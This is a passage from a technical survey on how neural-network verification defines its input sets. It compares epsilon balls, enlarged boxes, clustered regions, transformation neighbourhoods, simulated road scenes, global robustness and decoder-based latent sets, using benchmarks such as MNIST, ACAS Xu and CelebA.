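Several researchers have tried to make each proof cover more inputs by replacing the uniform ball. *VeNuS* (2022) gives each pixel its own range, so that the region can extend further in directions where the network's answer is stable. *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2023) describes a similar program called MaRVeL. It starts with a box that contains only the given input and enlarges it in small steps. At each step, a verifier returns the points in the box where the network comes closest to changing its answer, and the program uses them to decide which sides to move next. When the verifier finds a counterexample, the program goes back to the last box the verifier proved and stops moving the sides responsible. It normally finishes when no side can move any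 further.

In a two-dimensional example with the input (0.075, 0.93), the final box runs from 0.065 to 0.878 in the first coordinate and from 0.649 to 1 in the second. It extends only 0.01 to the left of the input but 0.80 to the right. An epsilon ball is centered on the input, so it could not cover the space on the right without leaving the box on the left.

The gains on pictures are smaller. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen ran the program on 50 inputs per network and compared the average width of the box with the width of the largest ball that the same type of verifier could prove:

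| Data set | Neurons | Width of largest ball | Average width of box | Minutes per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 0.073 | 0.196 | 42 |
| MNIST | 2,948 | 0.007 | 0.041 | 52 |
| CIFAR-10 | 800 | 0.015 | 0.047 | 21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,368 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 32 |

Unlike a uniform ball, the boxes also show which pixels each network depends on. But even in the widest boxes in the table, the average pixel can vary over only a fifth of the brightness range, while shifting the image by one pixel can change a pixel from black to white.

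Volume is a misleading way to report such gains. The regions in *VeNuS* contain 10⁴⁰⁷ times as many distinct images as epsilon balls, but on average they are only 1.28 times as wide. Small changes in width multiply across hundreds of pixels, so doubling every range of an MNIST box increases its volume by a factor of 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶. Neither the number of images nor the average width measures the share of new pictures that fall inside the regions.

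*LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2024) keeps the ball but moves its centre. One version finds the nearest adversarial example, looks for others in the opposite and perpendicular directions, and moves the centre to their average, repeating this until the radius settles. Another version collects many balls by stepping to the edge of one, verifying a new ball there and continuing outwards. On a three-input network that models power flow in an electricity grid, moving the centre made the radius three to nine times as large as with the comparison methods. On MNIST, most of the collected balls had radii below 0.07, and Chehade and colleagues didn't count how many test pictures fell inside the balls.

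VeNuS, MaRVeL and LEVIS enlarge a region for as long as the network's answer stays the same, which is a weakness if the region is used as the input set, because the property then holds by construction. If a network is insensitive to the strokes that turn a 3 into a 5, the region can grow to include the 5, and a network that is less sensitive to such changes gets a larger region. LEVIS also moves its centres away from the original picture, so after several steps there may be no real picture nearby to justify the label. These regions are useful for comparing how networks behave, but they don't establish that the behaviour is correct.

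*DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) avoids this circularity by choosing regions from labelled data before running the verifier. It groups nearby inputs into clusters and splits any cluster with mixed labels until each has only one label. Each cluster's region is a ball around its centre whose radius is the average distance of its members from the centre. *DeepSafe* then checks whether the network gives the cluster's label to every input in the region.

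On one ACAS Xu network, about 2.7 million labelled inputs formed 7,100 clusters with more than one member, or about 375 inputs per cluster, so one proof can replace separate proofs over many small balls. Gopinath et al. checked the 40 densest clusters with a limit of 12 hours each, proved 18 completely safe and found counterexamples in six. When they restricted the search to realistic combinations of speed and heading, four of the six still had valid counterexamples, which the system's experts considered minor borderline cases.

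The proofs cover less than the clusters. For ACAS Xu, the program formed clusters using straight-line distance, but the verifier couldn't handle that distance and used the sum of the absolute differences instead. With five inputs, the region it checked has about 5% of the volume of a round ball with the same radius. Volume is a better guide to coverage here than for images, because almost any combination of the five measurements can occur. The radius was also the average distance from the cluster's center, so the proofs exclude members farther out than that.

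On MNIST, the clusters were much smaller. The 60,000 training pictures formed 4,524 clusters of about 13 pictures each, with another 3,029 left on their own. Gopinath and colleagues checked the ten densest clusters and found counterexamples in all of them. They acknowledge that a region may contain inputs of another class if the training data don't represent it well, and then the network and the cluster can agree on the wrong label. Clustering is a more sensible way to set the size of each ball than using a fixed ε, but it still measures the distance between pictures by their pixels.

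### What epsilon balls are good for

As a model of an attacker who makes small changes, a ball doesn't need to contain future inputs. Tramèr and colleagues write the usual measure of how often such an attack succeeds as the robust error:

E over (x, y) from D of [ 1 if f(x + Δ) ≠ y for some ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε, otherwise 0 ].

Here D is the source of labelled inputs, E is the average over that source, and f(x + Δ) is the class the network assigns to the altered picture. The average is over new inputs, each with its own ball, so the balls around the training pictures don't need to cover them.

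*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* proposes replacing balls with activation patterns, but it still calls balls a fair test of robustness and objects to them only as a way of covering unseen data. A small ε also limits the problem of labels changing within the ball. *On adversarial training and the 1 Nearest Neighbor classifier* (2024) notes that researchers who test for adversarial examples commonly choose an ε so small that every point in the ball has the same label as its centre.

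A verifier can also help protect a network in use, if there is time to run it on each input. Suppose a picture x′ arrives and an attacker may have changed it by up to ε. The unknown original x then lies within ε of x′. If the verifier proves that the network gives the same answer throughout the ε-ball around x′, the network would have given that answer to x as well, so any attack had no effect on the answer, though the answer may still be wrong.

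## Input sets written by hand: transformations, simulated scenes and whole domains

Dimming the lights in a room changes nearly every pixel of a photograph, often by far more than 8/255, so an epsilon ball of that radius leaves out the darker photograph. But a single number, the amount of dimming, describes the whole change, and an engineer can define the input set in terms of that number.

### Transformations with a few parameters

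Let T(x, t) be the picture x after a transformation of strength t, such as a rotation by t degrees. The input set is then

S = { T(x₀, t) : 0 ≤ t ≤ r },

where x₀ is a known picture and r is the greatest strength allowed. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, call this a feature neighbourhood and study brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness. A set can also combine several transformations, with one parameter for each.

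Most verifiers take a separate range for each pixel, but converting the set into such ranges adds many pictures that were not in it. If the brightness can rise by up to 0.1, the box of pixel ranges also contains pictures in which only every second pixel has become brighter. The larger set also makes the bounds looser. In the earlier example, the function 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 had a minimum of 0.9 when two pixels varied independently by up to 0.1 around (0.5, 0.2). If both pixels change by the same amount t, again by at most 0.1, the function equals 1.4 − t, which is at least 1.3.

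Making t the verifier's input solves this problem. An extra layer in front of the network computes the transformed picture from t. For brightness, this layer adds t to each pixel of x₀. The extended network has one input, however many pixels the picture has, so splitting on inputs becomes practical again. Cutting the range of t into 16 pieces gives 16 subproblems, whereas cutting the range of each pixel in an MNIST picture into 16 pieces gives 16⁷⁸⁴.

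For deep networks, the difficulty is choosing the pieces. If a piece is too wide, the verifier fails and the time is lost, but very narrow pieces take too many proofs. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's program, VeeP, learns from the pieces it has already tried. It models the range proved per second as

V(δ) = α · δ · exp(−βδ),

where δ is the width of the next piece and the program estimates α and β from earlier steps. This speed is highest at δ = 1/β, but the program chooses a narrower piece if it predicts that the verifier would fail at that width. With a limit of 90 minutes, VeeP proved on average at least 96% of the largest provable range and took 29 minutes. Branch and bound reached 74% in 54 minutes, and equal pieces reached 73% in 62 minutes.

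These neighbourhoods can include pictures that look different from the original. As with epsilon balls, if the range is too wide, the label of x₀ will be wrong for some of the pictures. For example, a large enough increase in brightness turns any picture white.

Rotation is harder to handle than brightness because the rotated pixels don't line up with the original grid, so software has to interpolate and round their values. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) point out in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* that such transformations don't compose, so rotating a picture by 10 degrees and then by 20 gives a slightly different result from rotating it once by 30. Their method has to bound this error. It uses randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly transformed copies of a picture and takes a vote. The guarantee therefore applies to the voting procedure,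 not to the network alone, and it usually holds with high probability rather than certainty.

In return, smoothing can handle large changes. *TSS* (2020) tests brightness changes of up to 40% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and shifts of up to 8 pixels on MNIST. A shift of one pixel already fell outside the ball of radius 0.1. On average, certifying a shift took about 10 seconds per MNIST digit and 162 seconds per ImageNet photograph.

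### Ten micrometres of camera movement

MetaRoom, the VNN-COMP benchmark on indoor scenes, covers much less. Its designers scanned rooms as dense point clouds, from which a program can compute the view from any nearby camera position. The networks sort these views into 20 classes. Ladner and colleagues give 10⁻⁵ metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) and 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ degrees as examples of the camera movements in the benchmark. In a picture 56 pixels wide with a 56-degree field of view, that rotation would move the scene by about 1/4,000 of a pixel.

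A set that extends 10⁻⁵ metres in each direction is 2 × 10⁻⁵ metres wide, so covering one metre of movement along a line would take 50,000 such sets. Covering a full turn at a fixed position would take 720,000 sets of the size given for rotations.

The benchmark's format makes the problem harder than necessary because it gives each of the 5,376 pixel values a separate range. This lets the pixels vary independently, as in the brightness example, even though each movement has a single parameter.

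Even a wide range of transformations leaves out most new inputs. Rotating or brightening one person's 7 doesn't produce another person's handwriting, so each known picture still needs its own proof. A model of the scene can avoid this problem because it can describe every view without starting from a collection of photographs.

### Every view of a simulated road

Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, define the input set through states of the world. They write down which states matter and model how a camera turns each state into a picture. If 𝒮 is the set of states and g(s) is the set of pictures that the camera could take in state s, the input set is

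S = { x : x is in g(s) for some s in 𝒮 }.

The state also supplies the right answer, so a proof can establish that the network is correct and not merely consistent.

Their case study is a straight road with a centreline and two side lines. A camera at a fixed height can move up to 40 units to either side of the centreline, or about 2 metres, and turn up to 60 degrees either way. A small convolutional network receives a greyscale picture of 32 by 32 pixels and estimates the camera's offset and angle. The method, called Tiler, has five steps:

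1. Divide the states into a grid. Each cell, or tile, is 0.1 units wide (about 5 millimetres) and 0.1 degrees high, which gives 800 × 1,200 = 960,000 tiles.
2. Read off the range of right answers in each tile, from l to u. For the offset, this is just the tile's left and right edges.
3. Work out the range of each pixel within the tile. The program follows the ray from the pixel to the road, finds the strip that the ray sweeps as the camera moves through the tile, and takes the darkest and brightest points on it.
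4. Use a verifier to bound the network's answer for all pictures within these pixel ranges, from l′ to u′.
5. Compute the greatest possible error, max(u′ − l, u − l′).

Suppose a tile covers offsets from 10.0 to 10.1 and the network's output lies between 9.8 and 10.6. The error is then at most max(10.6 − 10.0, 10.1 − 9.8) = 0.6 units. The largest such bound over all tiles holds for every picture in the input set.

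Yang and Rinard used the verification method of Tjeng and colleagues for the fourth step, which took about 15 hours on 40 processors. They compared the proved bounds with the largest errors they found by sampling:

| Quantity | Proved maximum error | Largest error found |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | 12.66 units (about 63 cm) | 9.12 units (about 46 cm) |
| Angle | 7.13 degrees | 4.08 degrees |

The true maximum lies between the two columns, so most of the large offset error comes from the network and not from loose bounds. Large errors occur in only a small part of the grid, and for 99% of the states the proved offset error is below 2.65 units, or about 13 centimetres.

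Smaller tiles give tighter bounds, partly because even a perfect network can't get a bound smaller than the width of a tile. Total solving time was lowest for tiles of about 0.2 units. Smaller tiles took longer mainly because there were more of them, and larger ones took longer because more neurons were unstable, which slowed each proof.

These tiles are hundreds of times wider than MetaRoom's sets in both distance and angle. The simple scene probably explains much of the difference, since brightness on the road changes only at the edges of a few painted lines, and does so gradually.

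Computing time grows quickly as the simulated world gains detail. If the camera's height also varied in 800 steps, the computation would take about 500 days at the same speed. Other cars, shadows and worn paint would each need their own parameters. Yang and Rinard therefore expect the method to suit problems with few state variables and a camera or sensor that can be modelled precisely.

The tiles cover every picture of the simulated road as long as the model is exact, but a real camera would produce pictures they don't cover. In the model, the upper half of every picture is sky with a brightness of exactly zero. If noise makes one of those pixels slightly brighter, the picture falls outside every tile's pixel ranges, and no proof covers it. The system could detect this while running, because it is easy to check whether a picture lies within some tile's ranges. If it does, the proved bounds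 on the network's answer apply.

### Global robustness

Another way to avoid missing inputs is to use the whole domain as the input set. For MNIST, this is the cube of all greyscale pictures. Global robustness doesn't need labels for them. It requires that

for all x and y in the domain: if ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε, then class(x) = class(y).

No useful classifier can give the same class to every two inputs that differ by at most ε in each pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, any picture of a 7 can be turned into any picture of a 1 in ten equal steps, none of which changes a pixel by more than ε. The class has to stay the same at each step, so the network must give both pictures the same class.

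*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) solves this by letting the network abstain. Two nearby inputs must not receive different classes, but either can receive ⊥, which means "no prediction". The network then needs a band of abstentions at least ε wide between any two classes.

To build this band, they compute a number Kᵢ for each class, an upper limit on how much the score for class i can change per unit of distance in the input. Multiplying together the largest factors by which the individual layers can stretch a vector gives such a limit. If class j has the highest score, the score for abstaining is

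y_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of [ yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ) · ε ].

Suppose the scores are 5 and 2 and both limits are 1. For ε = 1, the abstaining score is 2 + 2 · 1 = 4, which is below 5, so the network answers with the first class. For ε = 2, the abstaining score is 2 + 2 · 2 = 6, and the network abstains because a change of that size might reverse the order of the two scores.

Whenever this network gives an input a class, the original network gives that same class throughout the ε-ball around the input. Building the network with ε/2 makes it globally robust at ε, because any two inputs within ε of each other have a midpoint within ε/2 of both. Any class the network gives to either input must match the original network's class at the midpoint, so the two inputs can't receive different classes.

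This guarantee comes from the way the network is built, so a verifier doesn't have to search. But a network that always abstains also satisfies it, so the guarantee is only useful if the network answers on real inputs. Leino and colleagues' network gave a correct and certified answer for 63% of MNIST test pictures at a straight-line distance of 1.58. That distance allows two pixels to flip completely from black to white, but not three, so it still doesn't cover most shifts of a digit by one pixel.

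### Ignoring uncertain answers

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, keep the ordinary network and exempt its uncertain answers. A classifier's scores f₁, …, fₙ can be converted into probabilities, and the probability of the winning class c is the network's confidence:

conf(x) = exp(f_c(x)) / [ exp(f₁(x)) + … + exp(fₙ(x)) ].

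The property requires that if conf(x) exceeds a threshold τ, every input within ε of x has the same class as x. At the boundary between two classes, the two highest scores are equal, so the confidence is at most 0.5. A network can therefore satisfy the property if its confidence is below τ at every input within ε of a boundary.

To verify this, Athavale and colleagues join two copies of the network into one larger network whose input is a pair (x, y). They also approximate the confidence formula with linear pieces that a verifier can handle. The approximation error is small for two classes but reaches about 0.34 for five. With five classes, the verifier therefore has to prove the property at a threshold of about 0.56 to guarantee it at 0.9. That proof may fail even if the network has the property at 0.9.

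They tested networks with up to 50 neurons on four data sets about people, such as loan applicants and law students. For the German credit data, they found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proofs above 0.75. The other three networks were robust at every threshold above 0.5.

In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) relax the property further by requiring the same class only if the network is confident about both inputs. Suppose a network is 95% sure that a picture shows a dog, and a small change makes it 60% sure that it shows a cat. With a confidence threshold of 80%, this is no longer a violation, because a user who rejects answers below the threshold would never act on the second one.

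Their program, TwoSafe, tracks the difference between the two runs through every layer, which gives tighter bounds than analysing each run separately. It describes a pair of inputs by a shared position and two small independent offsets. For one input between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the pairs are

x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b and y = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c,

with a, b and c between −1 and 1. The formula produces exactly the pairs that lie in the range and differ by at most 0.1. The program splits on a, b or c instead of on x and y, because cutting the range of both inputs at the same point would lose the pairs that lie on opposite sides of the cut.

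The lowest thresholds at which TwoSafe completed a proof were:

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | ε as a share of the input range | One input confident | Both inputs confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law students | 4 | 7 | 1/20 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Particle types at CERN | 16 | 80 | 1/1,000 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Human activity | 561 | 500 | 1/2,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Human activity | 561 | 500 | 1/200 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

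The lowest threshold tried was 0.6. The activity network recognises movements such as walking from 561 sensor values, not much fewer than the pixels in an MNIST picture. But its training method made it easier to verify, and it has only 500 ReLUs, while verifiers can prove local robustness for far larger networks.

TwoSafe also proved the property for an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs, with ε = 0.001 and confidence thresholds as low as 0.6, when the network had to be confident on both inputs. The proof covers only part of the domain, because it restricts three of the five input variables to narrow ranges. The property may also hold only because no input in the set reaches the required confidence. This was the only network for which the researchers found no sufficiently confident input.

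A user can also ask for the lowest safe threshold directly. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) describes VHAGaR, a program that computes lower and upper limits on such a threshold and keeps tightening them while it runs. After three hours, the average gap between the limits was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for an earlier verifier.

A proof over the whole domain covers every real input, but the property it proves is weak, since a network that confidently classifies every 7 as a 1 can still be globally robust. Counterexamples may also consist of inputs that never occur in practice. With ε at 1/200 of the range and a confidence threshold of 0.6, TwoSafe found two similar inputs that the activity network confidently placed in different classes, but a moving person may never produce those sensor values.

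### Relating several runs

Global robustness compares two runs of the same network, as do other useful properties. For example, a fairness property can require that two people who differ only in ethnicity receive the same answer. For a network trained on COMPAS, a data set about predicting reoffending, Athavale and colleagues found violations of this property even at a confidence of 0.99. At 0.999 they proved the property, which took almost three hours.

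Many verifiers accept only one network with a range for each input. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, show how to convert properties of several runs into this form with two small hand-built networks. To limit how much the scores can change between nearby inputs, the verifier's input consists of x and a change d, each with ordinary ranges. The first added network produces the pair x and x + d, and moves any value that has left the domain back to its edge. Two copies of the original network process the pair. The last network outputs

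η − max over i of |fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x + d)|,

where η is the largest permitted change in a score. The property holds if this output is never negative. The added networks use only operations such as maximum and absolute value, which ReLUs can compute exactly, so the conversion introduces no error of its own. It does make the problem larger, with twice as many inputs and two copies of every neuron.

Since 2026, the standard file format for verification problems has also allowed a property to refer to several runs directly. That year's VNN-COMP included 50 monotonicity problems for ACAS Xu networks in the new format. Monotonicity means the output moves in only one direction as a given input increases.

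Such properties are useful in aviation, where certification authorities have to approve safety-critical functions. Collins Aerospace contributed a benchmark whose networks estimate how long an aircraft part will last from 400 to 800 sensor values recorded over time. According to Ladner and colleagues, some properties change between 2 and 16 of the values by 5% to 40% around a recorded example, and others check monotonicity for shifts of 5% to 20%. The remaining properties require the estimated lifetime to lie within a stated range whenever the sensor values lie within their own stated ranges. These come closest to describing the conditions in which the system will operate. But because each value has a separate range, they also include readings that jump back and forth over time in ways that a wearing part may never produce.

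## Putting a decoder in front of the network

Yang and Rinard could cover every view of their road because they had written the camera model themselves. Nobody can write such a model for handwriting or faces, but a generative model can learn a substitute from examples. With g for the decoder and Z for the latent set, the input set is

S = { g(z) : z is in Z }.

Most verifiers can't accept S directly, because it is usually a bent surface in the space of pictures. They can accept Z, which the user can choose to be a box or a line. The method therefore moves the start of the proof from pictures to codes:

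1. Train a VAE or a GAN on pictures like those that the network f will receive, and keep the decoder (in a GAN, the generator).
2. Choose Z, such as a box around the origin of latent space or a line between two codes.
3. Feed the decoder's output into f, which gives one longer network, h(z) = f(g(z)).
4. Ask a verifier to prove the output condition Q(h(z)) for all z in Z.
5. If the verifier returns a code as a counterexample, decode it into a picture that a person can look at, and run f on that picture to confirm the failure.

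### How training shapes the latent set

A VAE's training maximises the following quantity, averaged over the training pictures x:

E over z from q(z|x) of [ log p(x|z) ] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ).

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over codes for the input x, p(x|z) is the probability that the decoder assigns to x given the code z, and p(z) is the known distribution that the codes should follow. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far q(z|x) is from p(z).

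The first term rewards good reconstructions. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) explains that, under the usual assumptions, maximising this term means minimising the squared difference between each pixel and its reconstruction. For verification, the term reduces the number of inputs missing from the learned set, because it gives each training picture a code that decodes to something similar. The match is rarely exact. When several pictures are plausible for the same code, the squared error is lowest for their average, which is blurry.

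The second term controls where the codes lie. Take one latent dimension, a cloud with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the standard bell curve as p(z). Then

KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

This is 0 for μ = 0 and σ = 1. It rises to 2.3 for a cloud far from the centre (μ = 2, σ = 0.5) and to 4.1 for a very narrow one (μ = 0, σ = 0.01). The penalty on distant clouds keeps the codes near the origin, where a box of moderate size can contain nearly all of them. The penalty on narrow clouds makes neighbouring clouds overlap, so the decoder is also trained on codes that lie between those of the training pictures. Without this overlap, a box in latent space could consist mostly of codes the decoder was never trained on, and the decoded set would be full of spurious inputs.

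The two terms conflict, and many VAEs multiply the second by a weight β. A small β makes reconstructions more accurate but the latent space less orderly. Parameshwaran and Wang set β to 0.01. GANs have a different objective. *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, 2021) summarises the common view that GANs produce sharper pictures than VAEs but cover less of the data.

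### An example with one code

Suppose a picture has only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and the decoder is g(z) = (z, |z|), with z between −1 and 1. The decoded pictures form a V with its tip at (0, 0) and its ends at (−1, 1) and (1, 1). The network is f(x) = x₂ − x₁ + 0.5, and we want to prove that f is positive on every decoded picture.

On the V, the output is |z| − z + 0.5. This equals 0.5 when z is positive or zero and 0.5 − 2z when z is negative, so it is never below 0.5. The property therefore holds for every decoded picture.

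It fails on the smallest box around the V, in which x₁ ranges from −1 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 1. The box contains (1, 0), where f = −0.5. This counterexample is spurious because no code produces that picture. The second pixel is zero only at z = 0, where the first pixel is also zero.

Joining the decoder to the network rules out (1, 0) as a counterexample, but plain interval bounds still can't complete the proof because the lower bound on the output is negative. As in the earlier example of bound propagation, interval arithmetic puts the absolute value x₂ between 0 and 2, so it puts the output between 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5 and 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5.

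Branch and bound can split Z at z = 0. Linear bounds then keep both pixels as functions of the same z:

- For z from 0 to 1, x₁ = z and x₂ = z, so f = 0.5.
- For z from −1 to 0, x₁ = z and x₂ = −z, so f = 0.5 − 2z, which is at least 0.5.

The property holds in both cases, which proves it. Splitting alone would not have been enough, because for z from 0 to 1 interval arithmetic again lets the pixels vary independently between 0 and 1, and the lower bound stays at −0.5. To prove the property by splitting alone, the user would have to cut this half into pieces narrower than 0.5.

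Since |z| is never less than z, a verifier that used this line as its lower bound could even skip the split. Other properties don't allow that. Suppose the network is |x₁| − x₂ + 0.5 instead, which equals 0.5 everywhere on the V. The midpoint between the two ends of the V is (0, 1), where this network outputs −0.5. A convex set includes the straight line between any two of its points, so any convex set that contains the V also contains this midpoint. A verifier that encloses the decoded pictures in a single convex set therefore can't prove the property, however tight that set is.

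### Following a line through the decoder

In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) wanted to prove that a network recognises the same attributes, such as baldness, as a head turns. They encoded a photograph and its mirror image and took the line between the two codes as Z. Decoding points along this line gives pictures of the head at intermediate angles. Any convex set containing these pictures also contains the midpoint of the first and last, which is one face laid over another and doesn't look like a real photograph.

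Their verifier, ApproxLine, follows the line itself instead of using convex sets. A linear layer maps a line to another line. A ReLU bends the line where the neuron's input crosses zero, so the program cuts the line there and continues with the pieces. A detailed decoder can produce so many pieces that the computer runs out of memory. ApproxLine therefore replaces runs of short neighbouring pieces with boxes and passes these through the later layers using interval arithmetic.

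Each piece or box also has a weight, the share of the original line it represents. If pieces and boxes with a total weight of 0.6 are proven to satisfy the property and the program can't decide the rest, the property holds on between 60% and 100% of the line. Sampling can also estimate this share, but these bounds are guaranteed.

Mirman and colleagues used 64-by-64-pixel images from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes. The decoder had 74,128 neurons and the attribute detector had 24,676. Over 100 pairs of photographs, ApproxLine's upper and lower bounds differed by less than 0.002 on average, and each pair took under 30 seconds. The exact method often ran out of memory, and a method based on convex sets could not prove anything. For one photograph and its mirror image, ApproxLine proved that at least 32 of the 40 attributes stayed the same along the whole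 line. In a second test, where the line added a moustache to a face, ApproxLine proved that 30 attributes stayed the same, and that the detector's answer on "no beard" stayed the same for between 83.522% and 83.528% of the line.

It is less clear what these proofs establish about turning heads. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, point out that a line between two codes may change more than the intended feature. For example, the person's gender may change along the way, or a line between a picture and a copy rotated by 30 degrees may include one rotated by 90. If the detector changes its answer, it may be correctly classifying a face that the decoder has changed. Mirman and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to trust either the decoder or the detector to test the other. A user who trusts neither can only test whether the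 two agree.

A line also covers a tiny part of a latent space with 32 or 64 dimensions, and each line starts from a particular photograph. *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021) developed the approach into a verifier called GenProve that handles changes in age, hair colour and head position, but its proofs still cover lines between codes.

### Where the right answers come from

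The head-turning property only requires the answer to stay the same. To prove that the answer is correct, the user needs to know the right answer for every code.

Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, solved this by training a separate GAN for each digit, so that everything the generator for 7 produces counts as a 7. They call a classifier δ-correct if, for each class c with generator G_c,

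P over z of [ class(G_c(z)) = c ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where z comes from the bell curve. Their definition of global robustness is stricter. With probability at least 1 − δ, a random code z must be such that every code within ε of z also produces a picture that the classifier labels c. This puts an epsilon ball around the code instead of the picture, so it allows changes in slant or thickness that alter many pixels at once.

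The allowance δ is necessary because the generators make mistakes. Fijalkow and Gupta showed 100 generated digits to five people, who correctly identified 96. The other four were unrecognizable or looked like another digit. A proof that had to hold for every code would fail on such pictures even for a perfect classifier.

They estimated correctness by sampling, using one set of GANs trained on ordinary MNIST digits and another trained on digits that they had also rotated, sheared and shifted. Some of the results were:

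| Classifier | Ordinary GANs | GANs with altered digits | MNIST test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, ordinary training | 99.38% | 93.80% | 99.80% |
| Large, training on altered digits | 99.25% | 97.66% | 99.84% |
| Training against adversarial examples | 98.87% | 93.17% | 99.6% |

The first two classifiers score nearly the same on the test set but differ by almost four percentage points on the altered digits. Two sets of GANs trained on separate halves of a larger digit collection gave similar results, although GANs of the same design could miss the same kinds of digits.

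Fijalkow and Gupta looked for violations of global robustness instead of proving it, and found some in less than a minute. A single local proof took between dozens of seconds and a few minutes, and estimating the probability to within about one percentage point would take 10,000 of them. At one minute each, they would take about a week for one classifier.

In *Generate and Verify*, Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) gave the codes a physical meaning. A network estimates a car's distance from a lane marking, and the decoder's inputs are this distance d and the car's yaw angle θ. The code thus contains the right answer, as the state did in Yang and Rinard's road, but here the decoder learned the camera's behaviour from 10,000 simulated pictures of 16 by 16 pixels. The property is

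|f(g(d, θ)) − d| < 0.25 metres.

Serrano and colleagues divided the codes into a grid of 20 by 20 cells and ran a solver on each cell. The solver proved the property in 218 cells, found counterexamples in 56 and could not decide the remaining 126. The run took 208 hours, with up to five cells in progress at a time. Each counterexample is a distance and an angle, so a developer can tell which situation causes the error before looking at the picture. Most failures occurred close to the line at negative angles or nearly three metres from it at positive ones.

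Distance and angle don't describe a worn lane marking. In a second experiment, Serrano and colleagues added gaps of various widths to the line and used a conditional VAE, which receives known quantities alongside its learned code, to represent the gap with one extra number. They had to keep the encoder small, because otherwise the extra number also affected the view of the road, and a decoded picture might no longer match the distance used as its correct answer. With the tolerance loosened to half a metre, the solver verified 89 of 242 cells and found counterexamples in 88.

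### Searching the whole latent space

Some properties need no labels. Toledo and colleagues tested 20 rules for a small network that classifies pictures of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset. One rule is that whenever the network answers "sneaker", it must rank "sandal" above "shirt". Such a rule should hold for every real picture, so they chose a Z that covers almost the whole populated part of latent space, a box from −3 to 3 in each of two dimensions.

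They ran four attack programs and three verifiers on each rule, with and without a decoder. Without the decoder, the verifiers proved none of the rules. With it, one verifier, nnenum, proved 25 cases, apparently out of 100, since each tool ran five times per rule. The comparison slightly overstates the decoder's benefit, because nnenum had stopped with a numerical error on many of the problems without a decoder.

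The decoder made the counterexamples much easier to recognise. Those from the attack programs had looked like static, but with the decoder many looked like boots, trousers or sandals. Toledo and colleagues measured the difference by reconstructing each counterexample with a larger VAE and comparing the result with the original. The median similarity rose from below 0.1 to above 0.6. But this measure favours pictures that a VAE can easily reproduce. The decoded counterexamples tended to score higher than real test pictures, even though they can't have been more realistic.

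The choice of decoder and latent set also affected how many violations the tools found. Toledo and colleagues trained 90 VAEs and ran the same attack with each. Between 866 and 1,306 of 1,500 attempts found a violation, depending on the number of latent dimensions. For one of the VAEs, widening the box from ±0.25 to ±1.25 raised the number of violations from 25 to 95. The clothing network and the rules were the same throughout. A search may therefore find no counterexample because the decoder can't generate the images on which the network fails.

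This matters for their largest test, on DroNet, a network with over 475,000 neurons that steers a drone from camera pictures. The ten rules limit how sharply the drone may turn when the network predicts a low risk of collision. An attack broke all ten rules when it could use any pixels, six when it was limited to pictures from a VAE and two when it was limited to pictures from a GAN. The other eight may hold for real pictures, or the GAN may not generate the pictures that would break them. Its pictures were sharper than the VAE's but contained fewer recognisable road features. Toledo and colleagues had already dropped the verifiers as unable to handle networks of this size, so they could not use one to find out which explanation is right.

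### From decoded pictures to real ones

Parameshwaran and Wang make the most ambitious claim about what a proof over codes establishes. Their system, SEVIN, verifies networks that steer a simulated car from greyscale pictures of 80 by 64 pixels. A VAE compresses each picture's 5,120 pixels into a code of eight numbers, and SEVIN labels the code with the steering action for that picture. SEVIN then gathers the codes for one range of actions, discards those far from their average, and takes the convex hull of the rest, the smallest convex set that contains them. It enlarges the hull slightly to allow for edge cases and uses the result as Z. A typical property to verify is that every code in the hull for left turns leads to a left turn.

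Parameshwaran and Wang tested two networks, one of them a ResNet18. Both satisfied all five properties, and each proof took less than a second. They also trained new VAEs on pictures with altered brightness or motion blur. Of the 50 checks with these VAEs, 45 succeeded. The ResNet18 failed two of the checks in which brightness varied by up to 50% in either direction.

They present a theorem that verifying the joined network is equivalent to verifying the controller. In the notation used here, its formula is

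min of f(x) over x in g(Z) = min of f(g(z)) over z in Z.

This is true for any decoder, since both sides go through the same outputs. But g(Z) contains only decoded pictures. At the end of the proof, Parameshwaran and Wang replace it with the set of real pictures that call for the action, and conclude that the proof over codes covers those too. They justify the equivalence by describing the decoder as a "bijective linear mapping" within each region, where "bijective" means that no two codes in the region produce the same picture.

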